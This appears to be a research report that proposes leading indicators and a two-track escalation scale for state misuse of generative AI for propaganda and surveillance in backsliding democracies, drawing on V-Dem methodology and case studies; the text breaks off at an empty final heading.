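# Leading indicators of escalating state misuse of generative AI in backsliding democracies

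## Democratic backsliding, state misuse of AI, and leading indicators

Democratic backsliding is a sustained decline in democracy in which an elected government weakens whatever could check it, such as the courts, the press or the election authority. Some of these governments now use generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code on request and can also read and sort large amounts of text. State misuse of AI means its use by a government, a ruling party or their proxies to deceive citizens, or to watch or punish them for lawful political activity. A proxy is a formally separate body, such as a friendly media outlet or campaign group, that acts for the government or party. A leading indicator is a publicly observable sign, defined in advance, that tends to appear before such misuse gets worse.

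### How backsliding differs from a coup

For most of the period after the Second World War, working democracies fell to classic military coups, according to Political Violence at Glance's *The Anatomy of Backsliding*. Backsliding, unlike a coup, usually has no single date. Bermeo (2016) argued in *On Democratic Backsliding* that open-ended coups and blatant election-day fraud had become rarer since the Cold War, while "executive aggrandizement" had become more common. This is when elected leaders remove the limits on their own power one at a time, often through the parliaments and courts that are supposed to impose those limits. In an executive coup, which lies between a military coup and executive aggrandizement, an elected leader discards the constitution all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992.

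Hungary is the standard example of slow democratic backsliding. It was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, came to power in 2010. By 2018 the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), which turns the judgements of thousands of country experts into scores, rated it an electoral autocracy, a state whose multiparty elections are not free or fair enough to count as democratic.

The slow pace of backsliding matters for forecasting. Unlike coup plotters, who hide their plans until the day they act, a backsliding government does much of its work openly, through bills, appointments and budgets that forecasters can track. But nearly every individual step has a legitimate counterpart in some healthy democracy, such as court reform or media regulation, so one such law alone is weak evidence of where a country is heading.

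V-Dem also supplies the standard count of countries in democratic decline. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found 44 in 2025, nearly a quarter of the world's states and home to 41% of its people. Twenty-eight of the 44 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those 28 have since become autocracies. V-Dem calls all 44 cases "autocratization" and reserves "backsliding" for declines that start in a democracy. The University of Gothenburg, which hosts V-Dem, treats the two words as synonyms in its announcement of the findings, *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies*, and "backsliding" has that wider sense below.

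The 44 countries include Burkina Faso, Niger and Myanmar, where soldiers seized power, and Kuwait, where the emir suspended parliament, so fewer than 44 are elected governments dismantling their own checks. Of the 28 that were democracies when their decline began, 15 (54%) have broken down, and Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy in decline is more likely to break down than to survive. But the 28 include only declines still under way in 2025. They exclude Brazil and Poland, which reversed their declines before breakdown, and Türkiye, where the decline ended in a stable autocracy. Eight of the 13 survivors joined the list only in the last two years and may still recover or break down. The 54% therefore describes the declines under way in 2025, not the chance that any given backsliding democracy will break down.

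### What generative AI adds to old methods

Governments manipulated public debate long before they had AI. Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson (2023), in *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence*, counted at least 47 governments that deployed human commentators to steer online discussion between June 2022 and May 2023, twice as many as a decade earlier. Such work can take a large staff. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that targeted the 2016 US election, needed a team of 400 to produce almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height, according to Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is two or three pieces per person per week, though the staff also had to maintain fake personas.

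Williams and colleagues then asked 13 language models to do the same kind of work. Most models complied with most requests. For most models released since 2022, human judges recognised the output as machine-written less than half the time. The newest model tested dates from April 2024, so a government today can get results at least this good.

Real operations give better evidence than laboratory studies. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Until 20 September 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word. From that date, they used one of OpenAI's models to rewrite the articles with a chosen slant. The published text sometimes included the model's instructions, which revealed the change. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, even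 compared with the site's busier months. The range of topics widened, and the new articles were as persuasive as the old ones in a survey experiment. Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that something else changed inside the operation at the same time. Because DC Weekly was a foreign operation aimed at Americans, the finding about cost and volume applies to a government addressing its own citizens much more than any finding about effect does.

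Cheap AI-generated political content is not always deceptive. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, interviewed people who make political content in India and people who defend against it in Taiwan. The Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, partly to lower their legal and reputational risk, and AI helped them work faster across languages and formats. By the definition above, a ruling party that posts an obviously artificial cartoon of its leader as a warrior has not misused AI. Counting every such cartoon would overwhelm a monitor with material that deceives nobody.

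Generative AI also helps states read text, a use that outsiders see much less of. DC Weekly's operators have already used a model to score incoming news stories for importance, apparently to help them choose which to rewrite. A state can use a model in the same way to sort its citizens' posts, complaints or messages. Clerks once had to do this sorting, so the number of clerks limited how many people a government could follow closely.

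An official example comes from the United States, where Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), receives tips from the public over the web. *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in DHS's 2025 inventory of AI uses, lists a language model that adds a short summary to each tip. The department says it uses the model to cut "time-consuming manual effort" and to get staff to urgent cases sooner. Sorting tips about suspected offences is not misuse in the sense used here. It would become misuse if officials used the model to act on tips about who had joined a lawful protest, which would require no new software. The presence of a tool is therefore weak evidence of its purpose, a problem with almost every indicator of surveillance.

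### Generative AI and older surveillance AI

Face recognition is an older kind of AI, trained for the single task of matching faces to records. The same department uses both kinds. FedScoop, a news outlet on government technology, reported that the department lists Mobile Fortify, an app that compares faces and fingerprints with agency records, alongside the language model that summarises tips.

The difference between older and newer AI surveillance is clearest in video. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, a US civil rights group, explains that older video analytics could find only the objects they had been laboriously trained to find. Newer models that link images with language can identify a zebra without having seen a picture of one, because they have learned from text that a zebra is like a horse with stripes. Users can search by typing a request in ordinary words. Schneier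 (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, cites *Financial Times* reporting that older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, while officers can now ask for two men handing each other a bag, or a person who has changed clothes several times in a day. The price has dropped too. Stanley put the analysis of video with Google's Gemini model at roughly ten cents an hour in early 2025. At that rate, a full day's footage from a thousand cameras would cost about 2,400 dollars. He also warned that these models still made bad mistakes, and a police force that trusts them without checking will accuse the wrong people.

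The two kinds of AI are most powerful when combined. Licence plate readers, face databases and social media monitoring used to be separate tools that people had to connect by hand, as Kugler describes in *Could AI Supercharge the Government Surveillance Stack?*. A general model can work across all of them. If cameras at a rally yield a list of names, a language model can go through everything those people have posted in public and write a paragraph on each by the next morning. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, similarly said that powerful AI can assemble scattered, harmless-looking commercial records, which the US government may buy without a warrant, into a picture of a person's whole life. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and wrote during a contract dispute with that department, so he is an interested party, but his technical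 claim agrees with what Kugler reports.

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced six AI systems, most of them for surveillance or policing, in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found features that enable authoritarian practices, including human oversight that existed mainly on paper and gaps in regulation, under both democratic and autocratic governments, although they had expected these features to vary significantly between types of regime. A forecaster therefore cannot tell which way a country is moving from the mere presence of a feature found in both the Netherlands and Russia, though changes in that feature may be a better indicator.

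### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Some weeks before a neighbourhood shop goes out of business, its shelves thin out because suppliers have stopped giving it credit. The thinning shelves are a leading indicator. A shutter that stays down on a weekday is a coincident indicator, because it appears when the shop closes. The shop's disappearance from the business register months later is a lagging indicator, which is reliable but comes too late to help anyone save the shop.

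Lead time is the interval between an indicator's first appearance and the escalation in state misuse of AI that it is meant to predict. An indicator is a false alarm if it had some other cause and no escalation follows. The base rate is how often comparable states escalate their misuse in a given year, estimated before looking at any indicators.

When an event is uncommon, even an informative warning sign can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose ten of every hundred shops close in a year, and thin shelves appear at eight of those ten and at 18 of the 90 that survive. Someone who predicts closure for every shop with thin shelves will name 26 shops, of which eight will close. The sign raises the chance of closure from 10% to about 31%, but the prediction is still wrong more than two times in three. The same arithmetic applies to escalation of state misuse, meaning a rise of at least one level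 on a severity scale within twelve months, because it is probably uncommon in any single country and year.

Annual democracy scores are closer to lagging than leading indicators. Cambodia, for example, was first listed among the declining countries in the 2026 edition, which dated the start of its decline to 2015.

### Why early warning matters, and what is missing

Media censorship is the most common tactic in V-Dem's data. It has worsened in 32 of the 44 declining countries, and repression of civil society groups has worsened in 30. Reporters and campaigners are the most likely to expose a forged recording or publish a leaked surveillance contract. As they lose their freedom to work, public evidence of misuse can shrink while the misuse grows, so a year with few reported cases late in a decline is poor evidence of restraint.

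Before that point, a court can still order a ministry to disclose what a system does. Editors can set up a way to check suspicious recordings before an election, and an AI company can close an account or turn down a contract while an independent judge can hear any dispute. Repair afterwards is slower. Poland changed its government in 2023, before its democracy had broken down, and in 2025 its democracy score was still below its 2015 level.

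It is less certain how much a warning can achieve. *Democracy in Trouble* compares democracies that survived an incumbent's attack with similar ones that did not, and the survivors owed a good deal to the incumbents' blunders. A warning gives opponents time, but they may waste it. False alarms can also do harm. A company that cuts off a government because of a bad signal may shut down an ordinary public service, and fewer people will listen to a monitor after it makes a false accusation.

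No validated set of indicators exists for escalating state misuse of generative AI. Validating one would require choosing the indicators in advance, testing them on countries where misuse escalated and countries where it did not, and publishing the failures along with the successes. V-Dem's Watchlist comes nearest, but it flags countries close to democratic decline, regardless of how their governments use AI. Sania and colleagues write that systematic understanding of how these technologies are operated "remains limited". The data are also becoming scarcer. Vesteinsson (2026) notes in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* that Freedom House, the US organisation that runs the main annual survey of online freedom, paused coverage of 34 countries in the latest edition and assessed 38.

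The indicators below are therefore a proposal, drawn from democracy indices, recent research and country cases. Whether they are any good depends on the answers to these questions:

- What counts as escalation, and how can two observers agree on its date?
- How much do democracy indices reveal in advance, and how late do they arrive?
- Which signs in AI media, in state surveillance and in law tend to come before escalation?
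- What can AI companies see in their own data that outsiders cannot?
- Would the indicators have given useful warning in Hungary between 2024 and 2026?
- Do they stay silent in countries where no escalation followed?
- How should a monitor turn a handful of signs into a probability, and at what probability should it raise the alarm?

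## Defining escalation so that it can be forecast

Two well-informed people may be unable to agree on whether a government's misuse of AI got worse last year. A forecast needs a question that both would answer the same way. The two-track scale below is this report's own attempt to provide one, and no team of coders has tried it yet.

| Level | Media track | Surveillance track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disclosed or plainly artificial promotion of the government | AI tools bought under independent oversight |
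| 2 | Undisclosed AI media, or AI media spread through proxies | Databases joined, or searches run across the general population |
| 3 | Invented words or acts attributed to named opponents or journalists | Use against protesters, journalists or the opposition |
| 4 | Sustained, state-funded use, combined with punishment of those who expose it | Routine punishment without effective appeal |

Level 1 is the lowest level on both tracks. It includes countries with no recorded use of AI and countries whose ruling party posts AI-generated cartoons of its leader, because neither has misused AI. Escalation therefore begins with the move to level 2. The proxy clause at that level covers cases where the audience is wrong about who is speaking, even if the picture is an obvious cartoon. It applies to a "citizens' page" that the party secretly pays, but not to the party's official youth wing.

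The levels are ranks, and the step from 2 to 3 need not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. Coders should therefore report a pair ("media 3, surveillance 2") and never a sum. The drawback is that a government at level 3 on both tracks gets no higher rank for the combination. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem when testing criteria for referring AI incidents to international bodies. Two of its ten test incidents reached level 3 of 5 in several categories of harm, and the severity scale had no way to combine those ratings.

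Coders score the surveillance track for any kind of AI, including older face recognition, because outsiders can seldom tell which software picked out a name. They note separately whether the evidence shows a generative model at work. (So a rise on this track is not always a rise in the misuse of *generative* AI.)

A tool bought without independent oversight also stays at level 1 until someone shows what the agency does with it. This is because weakening oversight is one of the signs that might predict escalation, and a forecast is circular if the same event is both the warning and the outcome. Level 4 has this problem on both tracks, since it includes punishing critics and the lack of an effective appeal. Indicators drawn from law and press freedom should therefore be tested mainly on the steps to levels 2 and 3.

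### Who counts as the state

Ministries, police forces, other national agencies and the ruling party count automatically. A city hall counts only if the ruling party or its allies run it.

Acts by proxies are harder to attribute to a state. The usual legal starting point is the International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which makes a state responsible for its own organs, for bodies it has empowered to exercise governmental authority, and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The lawyer Mačák reads instructions, direction and control as three separate standards, so any one of them would be enough. But the Commission's commentary takes up the International Court of Justice's test of "effective control", from a case about American support for the contra rebels in Nicaragua, under which dependence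 on a state is not enough. Under that test, a state would almost never be responsible for a newspaper that depends on government advertising and prints what ministers like.

That is a sensible rule for deciding whether one country owes another reparations. For a monitor it is too strict, so the scale uses a looser test with three kinds of link:

- Money: at least half of the body's income comes from public funds or the ruling party.
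- People: a party officer, an official or a close relative of either owns or runs it.
- Conduct: it repeatedly publishes government material before the government does, or publishes identical text at the same time.

A body counts as a probable proxy if it has two links, at least one of them established by documents. Shared messaging alone is not enough, because allies everywhere repeat each other. The 50% threshold is a guess that should be adjusted after a trial. Coders mark each event as "direct" or "probable" so that readers who prefer the legal standard can exclude the probable ones.

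Many events will remain unattributed. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, documented 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025 and attributed 35% of them, 29% to Russia and 6% to China (EEAS, 2026). About one in four of the 540 involved AI. Domestic proxies may be easier to trace than foreign ones, since company registers and advertising budgets are sometimes public, but a government that controls the registers can close them to the public.

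### Sources, windows and dates

Each score needs two sources with independent evidence, so five newspapers that repeat one fact-checker count as one source. Opinion pieces and unverified social media posts do not count; Sania and colleagues also excluded them. Coders give an event with a single source a provisional score, which they publish but leave out of the country's level.

Two coders work separately, and each attaches the supporting passage to every score. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 AI incidents, provides a precedent. Its released codebook ties every label to an exact quotation from the source, and other researchers can rerun the coding with a language model.

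The coders should publish how often they agree after correcting for chance, because raw agreement overstates how reliable the coding is. Suppose nine in ten countries in a trial are at level 1 and the rest at level 2. Two coders who assigned levels at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the real coders agreed 85% of the time, the corrected figure would be (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A figure that low would mean the definitions had failed.

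A country's level on any date is the highest level reached by any scored event in the previous twelve months. An escalation is an event that scores above that level. Items from one campaign count as one event. Gomez and colleagues found that judging incidents singly hides cumulative harm. For example, users of the Grok chatbot generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak, and each image on its own might rate only 2 or 3. At media level 4, "sustained" means that qualifying material appeared in at least three different months of the twelve.

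Some misuse has no clear beginning or end. A joined database keeps working long after it is announced, so a rule that counted only events would return the country to level 1 after a quiet year. Such arrangements therefore keep their level until a source reports that the state has ended them. Media campaigns, by contrast, do lapse. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020), which ranks influence operations by how far they spread, places Russia's Internet Research Agency much lower in 2019 than in late 2016.

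Every event gets two dates, one for the act and one for public knowledge, which is the day the second independent source appears. Nimmo notes that investigators very seldom find an operation at its start, so the two dates can be far apart. Suppose a ministry first searches for protesters' faces in March and the press proves it in November. An indicator that an observer could first read in June came three months after the act and predicted only the news, though it would appear to give five months' warning if measured against the November date. Tests on past cases should therefore measure lead time to the act. Forecasters working live can settle their questions only on public knowledge, so they should leave each one open for a further year before calling it a false alarm.

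### Two invented cases

In an imaginary country at media level 2, a page called Honest Streets posts a realistic AI video on 4 March in which an opposition candidate for mayor promises to close the town's hospital. She never said this. The word "satire" comes at the end of the caption, where phone screens cut it off. A ruling-party councillor runs the association that owns the page, and the association gets 60% of its income from ministry advertising. Public accounts and the company register document both facts.

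The association has two links to the government, so it is a probable proxy. Because of this, and because viewers cannot see the label unless they open the caption, the coders do not treat the video as a joke by private citizens. A fact-checker exposes the video on 6 March and four newspapers repeat the finding, but together they count as one source. The second source comes on 9 April, when a university laboratory publishes its own analysis of the original file. The coders then record a rise to level 3, dating the act to 4 March and public knowledge of it to 9 April. If the video had been a puppet show with the candidate's face on a puppet, the hidden sponsor would have put it at level 2, where the country already was, and there would have been no escalation.

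A second imaginary country is at surveillance level 1. Its interior ministry connects number-plate cameras to the tax and vehicle registers, saying it wants to find stolen cars. The contractor's annual report confirms the connection, and the country rises to level 2. Seven months later, a newspaper publishes a leaked log showing searches for the cars of four reporters. The ministry calls the log a forgery. Because the log is the only source, the coders publish a provisional 3 but leave the official level at 2. If a court authenticates the log a year later, they correct the official level to 3 and date the rise from the searches. Anyone who relied on the official level in the meantime would have underestimated the surveillance, but the same rule protects governments from forged logs.

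### Satire, campaigning and ordinary police work

Daepp and colleagues sort AI portrayals of politicians into four types, based on whether the AI is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal flatters or attacks. These types fit the media track well. "Soft fakes" (obvious and flattering) are level 1. "Deep roasts" (obvious and mocking) are also level 1 when the government posts them under its own name, since ruling parties have always mocked their opponents. Daepp and colleagues use "deepfake" only for hidden attacks, which are level 3 when a government or its proxy makes them about a named opponent.

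"Auth fakes" are serious AI portrayals that the politician has authorised, such as a speech dubbed into another language without disclosure. They are hard to classify because, read literally, the scale puts a prime minister's dubbed speech at level 2, together with fake grassroots pages. That would make normal campaigning in a multilingual country count as misuse. Undisclosed AI media should therefore count only if they mislead viewers about who is speaking, what that person said or what happened. Under this rule, a dubbed speech would count if it added a promise for one region only, but not if it were accurate.

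Opposition parties also make deceptive AI media, and a monitor that ignores this will look partisan. Coders should log it under the same definitions but not count it toward the level, because the scale measures how people who control public money and the police use AI.

Police have good reasons to search footage of a riot and will give those reasons whether or not they are true, so coders should not try to guess motives. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because assessors can rarely determine it in time, and pointed to the World Health Organization's rules, which apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Coders can often establish how the police chose the people they searched for. Searching for whoever burned a bus selects people by offence, while listing everyone who attended the rally selects them by political activity, which is level 3 even if nobody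 is ever charged.

Surveillance level 2 remains the weakest level on the scale because many healthy democracies would reach it. They routinely link databases, often to catch tax fraud. Forecasters who want to count only misuse in the strict sense should set their threshold at level 3 and report results for both levels.

### Use that never comes to light

Some governments will misuse AI and never be caught. No scale built on public evidence can count that misuse, so forecasters are predicting *documented* escalation.

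*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows that raw counts of AI incidents can be badly misleading because they combine how often people report harm, how widely they use the systems, and how often the systems cause harm per use. In one database, two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025 matched a question about chatbots and self-harm, but the number of harmful conversations behind the twelve could have been anywhere from 10,014 to 110,025. This is one reason to rank the worst documented act instead of counting acts.

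They also argue that trends are safer than absolute numbers if the bias in reporting stays stable, but in a backsliding democracy it does not. For example, if a government commits four scorable acts in one year and six in the next, while the share that reporters document falls from 75% to 50%, the coders record three acts in both years.

The best available answer is the same authors' "principled abstention", in which analysts decline to estimate when the evidence cannot support even a rough figure. If no independent newsroom, court or auditor in a country could have published a finding during the window, coders mark the country unscorable for that window rather than recording level 1 or a fall.

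### Use and effect

The scale ranks only use, which is what the state did, and not spread, which is how far the material travelled, or effect, which is what changed in people's beliefs or behaviour. The three are easy to confuse, and the literature offers little help in separating them, since EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* found that the frameworks it compared use different names for impact.

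SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that the only rigorous measure of influence is a change in behaviour compared with what would have happened without the operation, and outsiders almost never have that comparison. Nimmo gives the example of two opposing rallies that the Internet Research Agency secretly organised in Houston in May 2016. When the agency's role came out, analysts, including Nimmo, took the operation for a success, although turnout had been under a dozen on one side and about 60 on the other, and nobody outside the agency knew what it had hoped to achieve.

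A high level therefore does not mean great harm. A forged confession that 200 people watch ranks higher (level 3) than a cartoon that sways a million voters (level 1). Such a cartoon is a real possibility. An Indian consultant told Daepp and colleagues that he made an image deliberately "cartoony" and that its audience did not care whether it was real.

Monitors can record how far an operation spreads, but they should keep this separate from its escalation level. Nimmo's six categories of spread run from material stuck in one community on one platform to material that triggers a policy response or carries a call to violence. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* notes that these categories suit operations that need to go viral, which some AI-run operations do not. Its example is a service Anthropic shut down that used fake personas to promote clients' politics.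 Operations like that may work by building relationships, and a private conversation with a chatbot leaves almost no spread to measure.

### Comparison with six features of authoritarian practice

Sania and colleagues, who offer the closest existing framework, describe authoritarian practice by six characteristics. The characteristics are unordered, which suits the study's purpose of explaining how a system enables abuse, but they do not give a forecaster an event that can be dated.

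Much of it still maps onto the scale. *Coercive capacity* (the executive's monopoly on force) and *anticipatory repression* (intimidation before anyone has acted) appear in levels 3 and 4 of the surveillance track. *Information control* falls under both tracks because its definition includes invasive monitoring as well as propaganda. *Accountability erosion* is mostly a cause of escalation, and below level 4 it is covered only by the indicators, not the scale.

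Surveillance level 1 is vulnerable to *symbolic safeguards*, which exist on paper without real enforcement, because any government can appoint a committee and call it independent. Coders should accept oversight as independent only if the body can stop a system and has published at least one decision against the agency.

The scale does not cover *boundary control*, the drawing of categories that shut particular groups, often minorities, out of political life and rights. A government could use AI to single out an ethnic minority for police checks and stay at level 2, because the people it targets are not protesters, journalists or politicians. AI videos that slander a whole community without naming anyone would also stay at level 2. This omission follows from defining misuse around political activity, and it is serious because many governments that weaken their courts also campaign against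 minorities. Until someone builds a third track, coders should flag such cases separately, and nobody should read a low level as evidence that minorities are safe.

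## What democracy indices measure, how late they report and what they predict

A monitor with a scale of misuse still has to decide which countries to apply it to. Nobody can code every country by hand, so it makes sense to borrow a list from researchers who already rate the whole world each year. Their ratings are good for picking out countries that deserve attention but much worse for dating events, because of how researchers produce them.

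### From an expert's answer to a country's score

V-Dem relies on expert opinion. According to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), the project seeks at least five experts for every question in every country, and the latest round averaged 5.1. About 85% of the experts are academics, and around two-thirds are citizens or residents of the country they rate. V-Dem keeps their names secret because governments that care about their scores have a reason to pressure them, and it excludes anyone close to a party or to senior officials. For each year, experts choose an answer from a short ordered list and rate their confidence from 1 to 100.

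One V-Dem expert may answer "rarely" where another would answer "sometimes". V-Dem's statistical model therefore treats each answer as an imperfect measure of something that varies smoothly, such as how heavily a government censors the press. It estimates where each expert draws the line between one answer and the next, and how reliable that expert is. This works only if the experts' judgements overlap somewhere. If an expert on one country and an expert on another both answer "rarely", those answers alone don't show whether the countries are alike or one expert is more lenient. The model can compare the two experts if a third person has rated both countries, or if both experts have rated the same invented country from a written description. Roughly 600 of V-Dem's experts have rated more than one country, and V-Dem supplies the invented cases, which it calls anchoring vignettes.

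The model's output is a best estimate for each item, usually somewhere between −5 and 5, with a range around it that has a 68% chance of containing the true value. A reader should therefore expect the truth to lie outside the range about one time in three. Related items then combine into sub-indices, such as freedom of expression, and five sub-indices make up the Electoral Democracy Index. They are elected officials (O), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), suffrage (S) and freedom of expression (E), each between 0 and 1:

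Electoral Democracy Index = ½ × (O × C × A × S × E) + ½ × (O/8 + S/8 + C/4 + A/4 + E/4)

In the multiplied half, a low score on any one component pulls down the whole result, because universal suffrage is worth little if officials rig the count. The added half lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A country that scores 1 for elected officials and suffrage and 0.8 for the other three components has an index of 0.68. If the government then restricts the press until freedom of expression falls to 0.4, and the other scores don't change, the index drops to 0.50.

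V-Dem's headline rankings use a further index, the Liberal Democracy Index, which adds a component (L) for courts, parliamentary checks and the rule of law:

Liberal Democracy Index = 0.25 × EDI^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × EDI^1.585 × L

EDI is the electoral index. The exponent makes a country with an electoral score of 0.5 and perfect checks and balances score exactly 0.5 overall, so strong courts can't raise a country's score very far if its elections are poor.

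### When a decline counts as a backsliding episode

Since 2024 V-Dem's annual report has used the Episodes of Regime Transformation method to decide which countries are in decline. As Nord and colleagues summarise it, the method first looks for a fall of more than 0.01 in a year on the electoral index. If such falls add up to more than 0.1 within several years, the country is in an episode, which V-Dem back-dates to when the decline began. Smaller declines count as fluctuation. Under the codebook's default rules, an episode ends after five years without a further fall, or sooner if the score rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.1 in total.

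The 0.1 threshold is less strict than it looks, because the scores themselves are uncertain. V-Dem puts the United States at 0.74 on the electoral index for 2025, with a range from 0.69 to 0.79, which is itself 0.1 wide. A much lower threshold would include countries where only the people filling in the questionnaire had changed.

The choice of index matters because the electoral index leaves out courts and parliamentary oversight, which belong to the liberal component. A government that captured only the constitutional court could in principle go on for years without entering an episode. Between 2024 and 2025, the United States fell by 0.18 on the liberal index and by 0.10 on the electoral one.

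### The items closest to AI misuse

Of the several hundred V-Dem items, the closest to this subject come from the Digital Society Project, a survey of online politics that uses V-Dem's experts and statistical model. One item in the *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026) asks how often the government and its agents spread misleading viewpoints or false information to their own population on social media, from 4 (never, or almost never) to 0 (on all key political issues). Another asks how comprehensively the government or its agents monitor political content on social media, from 4 (not at all) to 0 (virtually all content).

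The definition of "agents" is helpful here. It includes unofficial operatives who do "off-book" work for the government, so an expert can count some of the proxies that the misuse scale tries to catch. But none of the survey's 37 questions mentions AI. (Its definition of social media still lists Friendster and Google+.)

Even without that gap, the items would be hard to use for detecting escalation, because they measure how much of an activity takes place, while the misuse scale measures what kind it is. A government that already spreads false claims about some key issues moves from media level 2 to level 3 when it first forges a recording of an opposition leader. But the number of issues it lies about is the same, so an expert has no reason to change the answer. The monitoring item has the same weakness, since a police force that stops sampling posts in general and starts listing people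 who write protest posts may well be watching less content than before. The survey also asks how likely the police are to arrest someone who posts political content against the government. That question comes closer to surveillance level 4, but it covers arrests regardless of how the police found the post.

The survey also has an item on false information from political parties, but it covers all major parties together, so a fall in the score could mean that either the ruling party or the opposition is spreading more of it.

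These two items aren't used in the main indices either. Nord and colleagues list the 20 items that have fallen in the most backsliding countries, and these include every item behind freedom of expression, such as censorship, self-censorship, harassment of journalists and media bias. None comes from the digital survey. A government could therefore reach the top of the media track without changing its democracy score, unless it also censored or harassed people. Most governments that reach level 4 will have done so, because level 4 includes punishing those who expose the material, but by then a fall in the score comes too late to be a useful warning.

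Still, the two digital items are free to use and go back to 2000. To count shrinking freedoms, Nord and colleagues treat an item as declining if it has fallen by at least 0.5 on its original scale (usually 0 to 4) and the uncertainty ranges for the two years don't overlap. A monitor could apply the same test to the digital items every March and look more closely at any country that shows a decline. Mechkova and colleagues strongly advise against relying on scores from three or fewer experts, which will rule out some small states.

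Adding questions about AI would not be hard. The survey already asks whether a government is able to filter or shut down the internet and, separately, whether it does so. Asking the same two questions about AI-generated propaganda and about automated analysis of citizens' posts would, after a few years, produce the first comparable worldwide record of either.

### How late the news arrives

Ten countries joined V-Dem's list of declining countries in the 2026 report. Nord and colleagues give each one a start year, which is the last year before the recorded fall. The delay is the number of years from then to 2025, the year of the data that revealed the episode. The table also shows whether the country was on V-Dem's Watchlist the year before. A "near miss" was at least halfway to the threshold.

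| Country | Start year | Years until the data revealed it | On the previous Watchlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 2023 | 2 | No |
| United States | 2023 | 2 | No |
| Madagascar | 2022 | 3 | Yes |
| Slovakia | 2022 | 3 | Yes |
| Slovenia | 2022 | 3 | Yes |
| Italy | 2021 | 4 | Near miss |
| United Kingdom | 2020 | 5 | No |
| Togo | 2016 | 9 | Yes |
| Cambodia | 2015 | 10 | No |
| Croatia | 2012 | 13 | Near miss |

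The median delay is 3.5 years and the mean is 5.4. Both are a year shorter if counted from the first year of recorded decline. The sample is small, with ten cases from a single edition, and a long delay can occur without anyone being much at fault. Cambodia's score, for example, fell by tiny amounts for a decade before the total decline passed 0.1. Escalation on the misuse scale happens within twelve months, so in a typical case from this table, a monitor who waited for V-Dem to declare an episode before watching a country would have missed three full twelve-month windows.

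The method is also slow to detect when a decline has ended. Comoros left the list in 2026 because its decline had ended in 2020, and Bangladesh and Tanzania left because theirs had ended in 2021. The previous year's report still counted all three declines as under way.

V-Dem releases its data once a year, in March, so its public scores took 14 months to reflect what a government did in January 2025 and about three months to reflect what it did that December. Experts can attach an exact day to a change, and some do, but the online form fills in 31 December by default. They rescore election items only in election years, so the US scores for 2025 on those items still describe the 2024 vote.

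Figures for past years also change. The number of countries in decline in 2021 was later revised up to 50, a record, and the 44 for 2025 may rise in the same way. V-Dem (2026), in *Download the data*, tells users not to compare index values between annual releases, because experts leave, new ones join, and those who stay may correct their past ratings when they learn more. V-Dem then reruns its model on all the data.

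Revisions to earlier scores make an indicator look more accurate when researchers test it on past cases than it was at the time. The 2019 scores in the 2026 release reflect some of what experts have learned since, so a researcher who uses them to "predict" what governments did in 2020 is relying partly on hindsight. A fair test uses the 2019 scores as published in March 2020, including any mistakes.

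### Which institutions weaken first

If institutions failed in a regular order, a country's place in that order would be a leading indicator. *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (2022), a V-Dem working paper by Sato and colleagues, examined declines that began in democracies. It found that parliamentary and judicial checks on the executive tended to weaken first, followed by the media and civil society, and then elections. V-Dem's 2021 democracy report described a somewhat different order, in which governments targeted the media and civil society first and elections last.

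The disagreement matters because the order of decline affects how much notice monitors get of AI misuse. If courts and parliaments weaken first, monitors get some warning before a government turns to the press and public debate, where the media track begins. If the media weaken first, propaganda and forged recordings could appear with or before the earliest signs of decline.

Nord and colleagues' figures for 2025 show which attacks on democracy are common, but not which came first in any one country. Among the 44 declining countries, censorship has worsened in 32, election authorities have become less independent in 25, and parliament's record of investigating the government has worsened in 20. The mix of attacks can also change quickly. Repression of civil society affected 22 of 45 declining countries in one report and 30 of 44 in the next.

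Both accounts put elections last, but some of that apparent order may come from the electoral calendar. If experts score election items only when there is an election, measured election quality cannot fall before the next vote, even if the government began preparing to rig it much earlier.

If courts and parliaments do weaken first, as Sato and colleagues' result suggests, V-Dem's episode rules date the start of a decline using an index that leaves out the earliest damage. A monitor who wants earlier warning should therefore track the judicial and legislative components directly and accept some false alarms.

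### Forecasts of regime decline

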